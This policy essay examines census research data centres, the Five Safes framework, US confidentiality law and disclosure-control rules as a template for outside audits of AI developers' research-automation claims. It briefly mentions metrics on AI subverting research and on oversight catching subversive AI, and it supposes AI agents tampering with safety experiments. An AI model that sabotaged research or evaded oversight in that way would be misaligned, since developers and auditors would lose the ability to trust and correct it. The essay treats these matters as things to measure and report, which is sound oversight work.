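# Statistical agencies' confidential-data access as a model for auditing AI developers' research productivity

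## How statistical data centres work and what auditors want from AI developers

Census bureaus and other statistical agencies hold records that firms would never publish, such as a single factory's sales, wage bill and tax data. They promise to keep these records secret and publish totals. Economists often need the underlying records, called microdata, because a national average can't show whether the firms that invested are also the firms that grew. Many agencies provide access through research data centres, which are controlled facilities, physical or remote, where approved outsiders can analyse confidential records but can't take them away. Agency staff check every result before it leaves the centre.

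AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, also hold confidential records that outsiders would like to see, showing how fast their research goes and how much of it AI does. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from such records, but outsiders have little to check them against. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that public benchmarks can't show how far AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The statistical agencies' arrangement is an obvious candidate for letting outsiders test these claims without making the companies' secrets public. Whether it fits depends on details that are easiest to see by following one project from start to finish.

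### One project, from proposal to published table

Suppose an economist in the United States wants to know whether manufacturers hire more workers after installing robots. She would apply to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC), a network of secure labs that the Census Bureau runs with partner institutions. Her project would roughly follow the stages described in FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026).

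A researcher who wants to use confidential Census Bureau data first submits a proposal listing the datasets she needs, any outside data she will bring, her tasks and timeline, and how her work will benefit the Bureau's own data programmes. The Bureau requires this benefit because it admits outsiders to further its own work, and a good idea alone doesn't entitle anyone to access. If the Bureau approves the project, she applies for Special Sworn Status, which subjects her to the same criminal penalties as the Bureau's employees if she discloses confidential information. She must have lived in the US for at least three of the past five years, and she must repeat the security training every year.

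Her badge then opens the lab. Her workstation is a thin client, a terminal without a hard drive, and the census files are not in the building at all: every calculation runs on the Bureau's servers. The lab network has no e-mail and no internet. She may not bring a laptop or a USB stick. She may play music on her phone, but only if she downloaded it beforehand. If she wants to add a commercial list of robot purchases, Bureau staff check that the proposal covers it and upload it for her. (Some projects qualify for remote access.)

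Approval covers this project only. If the data lead her to a good question about wages that she did not propose, she must ask the Bureau to expand the project's scope or write a new proposal. The Bureau rarely grants expansions, and never more than two per project. Browsing the records out of curiosity is illegal. Outside the lab, she may not tell anyone whether a coefficient was positive, even a co-author who has sworn the same oath.

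When she has a table to publish, she files a clearance request containing the results, a memo on the samples behind them, and supporting statistics on each sample, including how many firms it covers. A disclosure avoidance officer and the lab's administrator then carry out the output review, which checks for confidential content before release. FSRDC tells researchers to allow at least six weeks. Unusually large requests go to a Disclosure Review Board, and since the Bureau counts output cumulatively, she can't avoid the board by sending her tables in small batches. There is a quicker process if she needs only the sign and significance of her estimates for a conference talk. She receives the cleared file by e-mail and can't take anything out on paper, including her own handwritten notes.

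She can now publish, with a disclaimer that her views are not the Bureau's, but she remains bound to secrecy for life. She must also give the Bureau at least one working paper, a certification of the benefits she delivered, and a technical report that traces the work from the original files to the final results. If a journal's referees ask for more, she may reopen the project at most twice, for up to a year each time.

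The technical report is probably the most interesting of these duties for an auditor. It may contain confidential values, because the public sees only the abstract. It is meant to give Bureau staff and other authorised researchers a complete file from which they can reproduce the published tables. An outside reviewer who publishes a one-line verdict on an AI developer would need a similar report, or the public would have to take the reviewer's word instead of the company's.

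### The Five Safes

Designers of such facilities mostly describe them using the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by five questions. The table pairs each question with the control that the economist encountered.

| Dimension | Question | Type of control | In the economist's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Managerial | An approved proposal with a stated benefit and a fixed scope |
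| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? | Managerial | Sworn status and yearly training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Managerial | Thin clients, no internet, system logs |
| Safe data | How much could the records themselves give away? | Statistical | Light: she works on detailed records of individual firms |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose a respondent? | Statistical | Output review before release |

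A respondent is the person or firm that the data describe and that supplied them. The custodian is the body that holds the data, admits users and decides what information may leave.

The economist Felix Ritchie devised the Five Safes framework at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) over the winter of 2002–03. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), it was included in a proposal to the ONS board at the start of 2003 for a "virtual" research data centre for academics. The framework then had four parts. It left out "safe data" because the facility offered highly detailed records and the level of detail did not vary. By 2008 the ONS had added "safe data" so that the framework could also describe openly released files. A researcher in New Zealand suggested the name "Five Safes" in the early 2010s.

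Some organisations took the word "safe" in the Five Safes framework to mean that every dimension must be safe in the ordinary sense. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016) wrote *Five Safes*, the first detailed description of the framework, partly to correct this misreading. Each dimension is a scale, and a custodian can accept a lower level on one if the others are high enough. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, compares three ways of releasing data. When a file is on the open internet, the custodian can't control who uses it or why, so all the protection has to come from fully anonymising the data. When researchers download a file under licence, the protection comes partly from the licence and partly from blurring some of the detail. In a secure facility, the data can stay highly detailed because the custodian controls everything else.

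Ritchie's 2017 paper *The 'Five Safes'* classes projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical ones. He favours settling the managerial controls first and treating the statistical ones as residuals. He reasons that data access exists to serve users, that confidentiality is a constraint on that aim, and that a custodian removes detail from the data when no better solution is available. Ritchie presents this as the natural order of typical decisions and denies that any dimension outranks another. Green and Ritchie repeat the denial and add that sometimes the detail in the data is fixed in advance and everything else has to adjust.

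AI developers' internal records look like that exception. Companies don't design their chat archives or code histories for outside research, and removing every reference to a training method would often remove the evidence of who did the work. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the people, the setting and the output review. In practice, the result is the same as following Ritchie's order.

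By itself, the Five Safes framework gives a custodian no rule for deciding which projects to accept. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. They also limit their discussion to public-sector research because, they say, operational uses of data raise different problems, so their discussion doesn't cover an audit of a private company.

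### What research-speed data consist of

Research-speed data are a developer's internal records of how fast its AI research goes and how much AI contributes to it. They include surveys, task logs, code records, compute use and experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic inventory so far. It proposes 14 metrics and rates each for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it is to share. Several of the metrics go beyond speed and concern oversight, meaning how well humans understand and control what AI does in the research process.

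| # | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI scores on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low |
| 2 | Trials comparing AI, humans and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Tests of whether oversight catches a deliberately subversive AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| 5 | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
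| 6 | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
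| 12 | Division of compute among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| 13 | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14 | Lists of what AI systems may do unsupervised | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The metrics that bear most directly on speed also have the most obvious weaknesses. A staff survey (6) can ask researchers what percentage speed-up they get from AI on a given task. It costs little and reveals little confidential information. But researchers may overrate a new tool, or underrate a familiar one as their expectations rise, and they may leave out a task that AI has taken over entirely because they no longer think of it as part of the job. Time tracking (8) doesn't rely on memory, but it reduces staff privacy, and hours are a poor measure of quality. Compute efficiency (5) measures progress directly. If a model needs half the computation this year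 to reach last year's score, efficiency has doubled, but the metric doesn't show whether AI, better data or human ingenuity caused the gain.

Developers already closely track how they divide compute among activities (12) for their own budgets, and a shift towards running AI agents internally would be a good sign of automation. But these figures are especially sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute.

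For such sensitive material, they recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They name four candidates: high-stakes decisions (7), subversion incidents (10), the division of compute (12) and the compute share of spending (13). The selection doesn't exactly follow their sensitivity ratings. They leave out defects, headcount and permission lists, even though they rate all three as more sensitive than the compute share of spending. The proposal still resembles a statistical agency's approach, in which firms report in confidence and the public sees only totals.

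Chan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that companies would collect most of these numbers themselves. A developer might understate automation for fear of government intervention, or publicise flattering survey results to attract recruits and customers, so an auditor can't assume that errors run in one direction. They suggest having independent third parties corroborate the numbers, and having outside organisations collect the data under contract, using standardised protocols.

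### The claims an auditor would test

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a report on Anthropic's post of 17 September 2026, describes a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index rates research work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic says its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also says that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that none of the work it measured had reached AL5. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models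 to make the ratings.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, though people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

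eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, and warns against treating it as the number of researchers those agents could replace. That seems right, because the figure counts running time. An agent that spends eight hours watching a training run presumably counts for as much as one that spends eight hours fixing a bug.

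In fact neither company's headline number is a speed-up, if that means the factor by which AI shortens research work compared with the same work done without it. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is 60% of a project and AI makes it six times faster, the project finishes in half the time, a speed-up of 2. Even instant coding would only raise that to 2.5. By the same formula, if Claude did its 26% of the work in Anthropic's index instantly and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be about 1.35. But other things surely did change, since AI also contributes to most of the remaining work and humans now spend time supervising. The index is therefore compatible with a wide range of speed-ups, including a small one. OpenAI similarly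 warns that research has many bottlenecks and its overall pace probably won't match these metrics. Chan and colleagues add that automation could spread through nearly every task while one remaining human step holds progress back, and that automating that step could then accelerate progress sharply while barely moving the metrics.

An auditor would thus have two jobs. The easier one is to check whether the published number is correct as defined. For Anthropic's index, the auditor would check whether the sampled documents represent all the research, whether human raters would give the tasks the same levels as the rating model did, and whether anything about the sample or the model changed between February and August. For OpenAI's success rates, the auditor would examine the AI agent that decides whether a task succeeded, and ask what happened to the sessions that OpenAI left out because the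 outcome was uncertain. The harder job is to estimate the speed-up, because logs of AI-assisted work don't contain the necessary comparison with work done without AI.

Both jobs soon involve secrets, as OpenAI's own post shows. To illustrate the effect of new security restrictions in August, the company reported that the graphics processors allocated to its Astra-class models in certain training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week, that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, and that the rise offset about 85% of the fall. It gave no absolute amounts in that passage, but the three percentages together imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many processors as Astra, so Astra's share was about a quarter. OpenAI may not have minded revealing this, but the example shows why a custodian reviews results together as well as individually.

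### A fact about one named firm

The economist studying robots wants to learn about manufacturers in general, whereas an auditor wants to learn about Anthropic specifically. This difference causes most of the difficulty in applying the statistical agencies' model to AI developers.

A researcher may use the data only for what US law calls statistical purposes. FSRDC defines these as describing a group of people or businesses in aggregate, and the data may not inform a decision about any particular one. Even revealing that a firm appears in the data counts as a disclosure. Suppose an auditor submitted this sentence for output review: "Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, as the company claimed." It names a respondent, it covers only one firm when the rules require more, and people want it so that they can make decisions about that firm. Rounding the figure or adding noise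 would fix none of these problems. The rules mention audits once, among the grounds for sworn status, but that passage concerns people whom federal law requires to audit the Census Bureau itself.

Compiling industry-wide aggregates would be a statistical use of developers' data. A confidential average could be very useful to a government that wants to know how far AI research as a whole has become automated, if there are enough developers to keep the average from revealing any one developer's figure. The average would not help determine whether Anthropic's 26% is right.

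The auditor's job is easier than the statistical agency's in one respect. A firm in the census has published nothing about its return, so any figure that someone could trace back to the firm is a leak. Anthropic has already announced its 26% figure, so a verdict on it reveals little that the company hasn't chosen to disclose. The confidential information is in the tasks, experiments and people behind the figure. These include thousands of tasks and many researchers, all inside one company, so rules for publishing facts about groups might well protect them, provided the company accepts that it will be named in the result.

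The economist also takes the Bureau's files as given. She may worry about errors in a firm's return, but she can't ask the firm about them, and her project doesn't depend on catching it in a lie. An auditor has to consider that the records may be incomplete or that the company may have chosen them to make a point, and so has to ask where they came from and what is missing. That is hard to do in a locked room with a prepared dataset. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic intends to go much further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. Some outside reviewers, including the non-profit METR, have already worked with developers' internal material. Such broad access suits an auditor's questions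 much better than a thin client does, but it leaves far more to the evaluators' discretion and any agreements they have signed.

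## What the laws and contracts require of people and projects

Federal criminal law requires researchers in a census data centre to keep firms' data secret, while an evaluator working inside an AI developer owes secrecy under whatever agreement they signed with the company. The same law also bars officials from using a firm's census return to tax, regulate or prosecute that firm. An AI audit could copy the researcher's duty fairly easily, but the restriction on government is much harder to copy because many people want audits of AI developers so that someone can act on the results.

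### How an outsider gets sworn status

Title 13 of the US Code, the census law, lets only sworn officers and employees look at individual returns. It also lets the Census Bureau take on "temporary staff", including employees of private organisations, provided they swear to keep the same secrets. The Bureau calls this position Special Sworn Status. Legally, the economist studying robots is there to assist the Bureau, which is why her work must benefit its programmes.

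Once the Bureau has approved her project, a researcher gives fingerprints and undergoes a background investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). The depth of the investigation depends on the data and on how she will access them. Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, set out four levels of requirements for federal statistical agencies in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2022). At the lowest level, applicants prove their identity and complete training. The next level adds signed agreements, and the upper two add a background investigation. Young puts the research data centres at the top level, which requires the kind of investigation the government uses for its moderate-risk jobs.

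The economist also swears to observe section 9 of Title 13, the confidentiality section, and takes courses on data stewardship, census law, tax-data law and cybersecurity. FSRDC requires even researchers whose projects use no tax data to take the tax course, because they might see tax data in the lab. She has to renew her status every fiscal year and report any change of affiliation, address, citizenship or visa.

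A researcher who discloses a firm's data faces up to five years in prison, a fine or both under section 214 of Title 13. The statute still puts the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a general provision on fines may supersede that figure, and FSRDC tells researchers that the maximum is $250,000. The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (CIPSEA), which covers data that federal agencies collect under a pledge to use them only for statistics, explicitly sets the same maximums of five years and $250,000. CIPSEA's penalties apply only to people who wilfully make a disclosure they know is illegal. Title 13 may be stricter, since a brochure in FSRDC's handbook warns that its penalties can apply to a mistake. If the disclosed data are tax data, the taxpayer can also sue. An undated fact sheet from the Atlanta Research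 Data Center lists damages of up to $1,000 per disclosure, or actual and punitive damages.

The Bureau has its own penalties for lesser offences. If the economist shows a table at a seminar before the output review has cleared it, and the table turns out to be harmless, the Bureau suspends her access for a first offence and normally sends a copy of its warning letter to her department head. A second offence brings a one-year ban on new projects and a letter to the head of her university, and a third ends her sworn status and bars her from the programme for life. The Bureau can be more lenient about the letters if the lapse was an accident, especially if she reported it herself. If the table did break the confidentiality rules, the Bureau suspends her status at once and may refer the case to the Department of Justice. Two breaches within a year can close the whole data centre, so her colleagues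 and the host university also have good reason to want her to follow the rules.

Under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority separately accredits the researcher, the project and the facility that processes the data, and outside researchers don't become temporary staff. A researcher needs either a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content or about three years of quantitative research experience. She must also take a course on handling data safely, pass a test, sign a declaration and appear on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years. Unlawful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, and the Act protects information that identifies companies as well as people. The project must serve the public good, but it doesn't have to help the statistics office.

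The British version is the better template for an AI audit, because an auditor shouldn't have to promise to advance the aims of whoever holds the data. But the Act covers only data that public authorities hold, so it wouldn't cover an AI developer's records until a public body had collected them.

### What a project has to show

In the US, agencies used to have their own application procedures, so a researcher whom one agency trusted might have to apply from scratch at another. Young's memorandum gave 16 statistical agencies and units a Standard Application Process, with a single data catalogue, application form and set of criteria. An agency can approve a proposal, reject it or send it back for revision, and a rejected applicant can appeal. The right-hand column below applies the criteria to an audit of Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its research.

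| Criterion | What the proposal must show | An audit of the 26% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical purpose | It describes groups and identifies nobody | Fails, because the result concerns one named company |
| Allowed use | It fits the law and the promises made to those who supplied the data | Passes if the company agreed to an audit beforehand |
| Disclosure limitation | Its results can appear without exposing respondents | Fails for the company, could pass for its staff |
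| Demonstrated need | Public data can't answer the question | Passes |
| Feasibility | The design, the agency's support and the applicant's skills are adequate | Depends on access to people and systems as well as files |
| Public trust | It won't endanger the agency's ability to do its job and collect data | Doubtful if the company objects |
| Programme benefit, where the law requires it | It helps the programme that collected the data | Has no equivalent yet |

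A law on AI audits would have to replace the criteria on statistical purpose and disclosure limitation. It could leave out the programme benefit criterion, because Young lets agencies demand such a benefit only where a statute, such as Title 13, requires it.

The public-trust criterion would cause more trouble. It lets an agency refuse a project that might threaten its ability to collect data, and Young's memorandum mentions firms among the suppliers whose cooperation is at stake. The Census Bureau has millions of respondents, so one firm's objection hardly matters to it, but a custodian that depended on a handful of AI developers would be in a much weaker position. Any of them could announce that a planned audit had shaken its trust, which would give the custodian an official reason to drop the audit. Under Young's memorandum, the agency itself reconsiders a proposal on appeal, which wouldn't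 reassure an auditor whose custodian had just given in to pressure. An AI version of the criterion should probably cover only the risk of a leak, not the risk that a company will dislike the result.

Projects that use tax data must meet further conditions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supplies the data to the Census Bureau for the economic census, the ten-yearly population census and related surveys, so a project has to fit one of those programmes. The Bureau and the IRS must both approve the use. A file that contains any tax data falls entirely under the tax rules. AI developers' records may raise a similar problem, because they could include material from customers, contractors or suppliers of computing power, and a developer that has agreed to an audit can't necessarily agree on their behalf.

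### What the firms get in return

Section 9 of Title 13 allows officials to use census returns only for statistical purposes and forbids them to publish anything that identifies a firm or person. CIPSEA extends similar protection to other agencies' data. It defines a nonstatistical purpose as any use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits, such as regulation or law enforcement. Release under the Freedom of Information Act also counts as nonstatistical.

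Businesses got confidentiality protection for their census data before individuals did. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces this protection to late nineteenth-century statisticians who wanted full and accurate answers from companies. In the early 1900s the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated trusts, wanted to see the manufacturing returns. The cabinet secretary in charge of both bureaus ordered the census director to provide them, but the director refused and the cabinet took his side. Congress then wrote confidentiality for business returns into the law for the 1910 census.

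President Taft's census proclamation went further than the statute, assuring everyone that their answers couldn't harm them. But during the First World War, officials used individual answers from the 1910 census to prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. The statute's secrecy clause covered only business data, and the officials argued that a proclamation didn't have the force of law. Congress can also change a statute. In March 1942 it set aside census confidentiality for uses connected with the war, and the exception lasted until 1947. A company that submits data under such a law is therefore trusting future legislators as well as current officials.

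### The St. Regis case

In 1956 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began asking the St. Regis Paper Company about firms it had bought. Three years later, after a subpoena, months of letters and nine formal orders, the company was still withholding some of the material, including its file copies of its census reports. The Census Bureau had printed on the forms that they couldn't be used for "taxation, investigation or regulation". It had also supplied a duplicate of each form and told the company to keep it on file. St. Regis argued that the duplicates were confidential too. An appeals court had accepted the same argument in a 1960 case about Beatrice Foods, reasoning that the FTC couldn't get the originals from the Bureau and shouldn't get the same information indirectly.

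In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled against the company by six votes to three. Justice Clark's opinion held that section 9 binds only the officials who receive census reports and doesn't make the information secret. It also held that neither a presidential proclamation nor a notice on a form could extend what Congress had written. The company owed the government $100 for each day it had failed to file the reports that the FTC had ordered. Justice Black, dissenting, accused the government of "picayunish haggling" over the scope of its own promise. Within the government, the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of the Budget thought that the company's copies of its census reports were immune from compelled disclosure, while the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division disagreed. The Solicitor General, who argued the case for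 the government, told the Court that on balance the copies deserved protection.

*Confidentiality of Census Reports* (House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, 1962) records the hearings Congress held the following summer. The main bill would have protected "information, reports, and other data" that a firm had kept. The administration supported the aim but worried that this wording might keep antitrust lawyers from obtaining ordinary sales and production figures. It asked Congress to substitute "census reports", and section 9 now uses that narrower phrase. No agency can demand a firm's file copy of its census report, and nobody can use that copy as evidence without the firm's consent.

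This immunity covers only the firm's report to the Bureau, and Congress left regulators free to get the same facts by other means. A regulator can ask a firm about a factory's output, even in the same words the Bureau used, and the firm has to answer. The answer may differ from the one in the census, since the Bureau accepts estimates and preliminary figures that wouldn't be acceptable in a legal case. Confidential statistics about AI research could coexist with inspections of AI developers on similar terms.

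### Does immunity make firms candid?

Supporters of the statistical-purpose rule argue that the honest answers it encourages justify its restrictions. They say a firm will fill in its return fully if it knows the return can't hurt it, but will be more guarded after seeing a return used in an antitrust case. If they're right, an audit with consequences would damage the records it relies on. The 1962 hearings are a good test of this argument, because firms had just learned that their protection was incomplete and officials were watching how they reacted.

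Richard Scammon, the census director, testified that only about 75% of large companies were answering a new monthly survey of regional retail sales. Before the decision, the cooperation rate among very large retailers had generally been above 90%. In one typical week, his officials tried to recruit seven large companies, and all seven brought up St. Regis. The Secretary of Commerce wrote that some companies had destroyed their file copies. Ewan Clague, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, whose surveys were entirely voluntary, had seen less damage. He said his statistics were "still flowing", though a minority of firms worried him.

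The FTC gave the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service a different account. It said that over the previous three years it had sent well over 100 requests that let companies either write new answers or photocopy the relevant parts of their census reports. A quick check had found no company that objected to supplying the copies. Several companies that hadn't kept copies got them from the Census Bureau to give to the FTC.

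None of this evidence is strong. The 75% comes from a new survey and the 90% describes earlier cooperation in general, so the novelty of the survey may explain part of the gap. Scammon admitted that he couldn't measure the effect of the decision exactly. The companies that replied to the FTC presumably knew that it could compel an answer. Both agencies also had a stake in the bill. More importantly, they counted companies that cooperated, and a company can cooperate without telling the truth. Neither Scammon nor the FTC compared census returns with companies' actual books.

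Clague's account of how the damage happens is probably the more useful testimony for AI audits. He said a firm's accounting department can rearrange its figures to fit a questionnaire and make good estimates for missing items. If the answers might lead to litigation, the legal department takes over, and even an honest firm may substitute less useful information because it seems safer. Data on research speed include many similar estimates, such as a researcher's informal guess on an internal survey that AI saved her about a third of her week. If that number could trigger regulation, a company lawyer would want to see the survey first. Anthropic built its index partly from Slack messages, and a company that feared an audit could delete messages sooner or tell its staff to write less down, much as some firms destroyed their file copies.

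A law could make reporting compulsory and punish lies. When the FTC pursued St. Regis, it could order a company to file a report, and a wilfully false entry carried up to three years in prison. The statistical agencies rely on a similar threat. CIPSEA allows an agency to give a confidential submission to prosecutors if the respondent supplied false statistical information, unless another federal law forbids it. A firm's immunity in the statistical system therefore covers only truthful answers, including embarrassing ones.

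Penalties should work well for facts that can be checked against other records. A developer that misreported how many processors it gave to AI agents would also have to falsify its scheduling logs and budgets without any employee noticing. Penalties would work badly for estimates, because no prosecutor could show that a researcher who reported a 20% speed-up privately believed it was 40%. Scammon predicted that compulsory answers would become hedged and evasive if firms feared how the government would use them, and for staff surveys he was probably right. An audit backed by penalties would therefore lose some of the value of surveys but keep most of the value of logs. That loss seems acceptable, because researchers' impressions of their own speed were never the best evidence.

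Dividing the work between two bodies may also avoid this trade-off. A statistical body could survey staff at every developer under a promise of immunity and publish only industry averages, while an auditor with separate powers examined the logs. CIPSEA already requires a statistical agency that also collects data for nonstatistical purposes to distinguish those data clearly and warn the public before collecting them. Under such a rule, developers would know in advance which answers could have consequences. Researchers might still doubt the promise of immunity while auditors were examining their logs.

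### What an oath for AI auditors would need

Without a new law, an auditor would have to rely on a private non-disclosure agreement. The Atlanta Research Data Center's fact sheet shows how such a contract can differ from an oath, because the center's members are bound by both. The contract requires them to keep one another's confidential information from third parties for three years after receiving it, and the owner must identify the information in writing as confidential. Their oath to keep the Bureau's data secret lasts for life. A developer could write a stricter contract, though three years may be long enough for figures on computing power, which quickly become outdated.

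The more important difference is who enforces the duty. Under a contract, the company whose claims the auditor is checking decides whether she has broken it and whether to sue her, and she has to take that into account before publishing an unflattering result. Under Title 13, the Bureau decides whether a breach has occurred and the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute. A firm that dislikes a researcher's findings can't enforce the oath against her itself, although it can sue over a disclosure of its tax data.

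A contract also can't bind a regulator that never signed it. The FTC obtained St. Regis's file copies of its census reports despite the Census Bureau's printed assurance of confidentiality and a president's proclamation. A confidentiality clause between a developer and its auditor presumably wouldn't block a subpoena either, so the auditor's notes could become evidence against the company, which gives the company a reason to show the auditor less. Congress would have to pass a statute to protect the notes, as it did for the file copies.

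CIPSEA has an exception that might allow an agency to publish a verdict on a named company. The agency may disclose identifiable data for a nonstatistical use if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. The exception covers only disclosure, so the agency's sworn researchers, who may use the data only for statistics, couldn't carry out the audit themselves. The company could also wait to see the result before deciding whether to consent. A law for AI auditors would need to secure the company's consent at the start and stop the company from withdrawing it.

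An oath on the census model could also stop an auditor from reporting a danger. Suppose she finds that AI agents have been tampering with a developer's safety experiments and that the managers know. The confidentiality provisions of section 9 and CIPSEA contain no exception for danger. She could tell the custodian's sworn staff, but they couldn't use the information to alert a regulator, because regulation is a nonstatistical purpose. Because there is an exception for false submissions, the custodian could send the developer's answer to prosecutors if it falsely denied the tampering, but would have to keep the answer confidential if it truthfully reported the tampering.

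General whistleblower laws might protect the auditor, but she shouldn't have to risk five years in prison by relying on them. A statute for AI auditors should name an official whom she may tell without the company's permission and specify which dangers she may report. It should also protect her if she reports in good faith but is wrong. The official would need to know about the tampering but not how the company trains its models, so the exception needn't expose many secrets. A developer could agree to the same exception in a contract now, without waiting for Congress.

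Sworn status does little to restrict an auditor's next job. FSRDC researchers must report a change of affiliation and remain bound to secrecy, but Title 13's provision on temporary staff doesn't bar them from joining a respondent's competitor. It even lets employees of private companies take the oath. This seldom matters for economists, because most of them probably stay in universities and the returns they read describe past years. An AI evaluator, by contrast, could get an offer from a rival developer while everything she saw is still current. If she knows that one company spent months on a training method that failed, she can steer her new team away from it without saying why. Section 9 forbids using census data for such purposes, but the criminal penalties in section 214 are for publishing or communicating the data, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she had done either.

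The rules would have to add a waiting period before an evaluator could work for another developer. It should be longer for people who saw training methods than for people who saw only survey results, and someone would have to pay them in the meantime. Evaluators should also declare their investments and consulting work, and withdraw from an audit while they discuss a job with any developer, including the one they are auditing, since the hope of a job there could make them lenient. The waiting period too would probably need a statute, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that keep people from working for a competitor.

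## What disclosure theory permits when there are few firms

An oath can stop an auditor from passing on what she has read, but her published results could still reveal a developer's confidential data to its rivals. Statistical agencies have the same problem, because a firm's competitors study the published figures for its industry. Before releasing a result, an agency checks how closely a well-informed competitor could estimate one firm's figure from it. This check works well for industries with hundreds of firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and each already knows a good deal about the others.

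### Rules for publishing a total

Suppose several developers tell a custodian how many processors they give to AI agents that do research for them, and the custodian wants to publish the total. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), sets out the rules that agencies use most often.

Under the minimum-count rule, the custodian withholds any total with fewer than a minimum number of contributors, usually three. With one contributor, the total is that firm's figure. With two, each firm can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three or more, a firm that subtracts its own figure learns only the sum of the others', unless some of the firms share what they know. Many research facilities require at least ten contributors. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, argues that three is the only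 threshold with an objective statistical basis, and that facilities use ten mainly because other facilities do.

A rule that only counts firms ignores their size. If a region has 51 mining companies and one of them has 99% of the turnover, the published total nearly reveals that company's turnover. Under the (n,k) dominance rule, the custodian prevents this by withholding a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it. But a custodian that checks only the largest contributor can still miss a leak. Suppose the total is 100,000 and the two largest firms contributed 50,000 and 49,000. With n = 1 and k = 90, the custodian would publish this total. The second firm could then subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival's figure is at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

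The p-percent rule tests for exactly this subtraction. Call the total T and the two largest contributions x1 and x2. The second-largest firm knows x2, so it can estimate the largest firm's figure as T − x2. This estimate is too high by T − x1 − x2, which is what all the smaller firms contributed together. The custodian withholds the total if that error is less than p% of the largest firm's figure:

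T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1.

The custodian needs to check only how closely the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure. Any other firm that subtracts its own figure from the published total gets an estimate of any rival with a larger error relative to that rival's true figure.

In this example, p = 10 and two invented groups of developers have contributions measured in thousands of processors. In the first group, five developers contribute 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4. The remainder after the top two is 20 and the limit is 5, so the custodian can publish the total of 100. The developer with 30 can work out only that the leader has at most 70. In the second group, four developers contribute 60, 35, 3 and 2. The remainder is 5 and the limit is 6, so the custodian must withhold the total, which is also 100. If the custodian published it, the developer with 35 would estimate the leader's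 contribution of 60 as 65.

| Rule | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 60, 35, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum count of 10 | Fails | Fails |
| Dominance rule with n = 2, k = 90.9 | Passes (top two have 80%) | Fails (top two have 95%) |
| p-percent rule with p = 10 | Passes (20 against 5) | Fails (5 against 6) |

The minimum count matters because a custodian that required ten contributors could never publish a total for either group, no matter how evenly the developers shared the processors.

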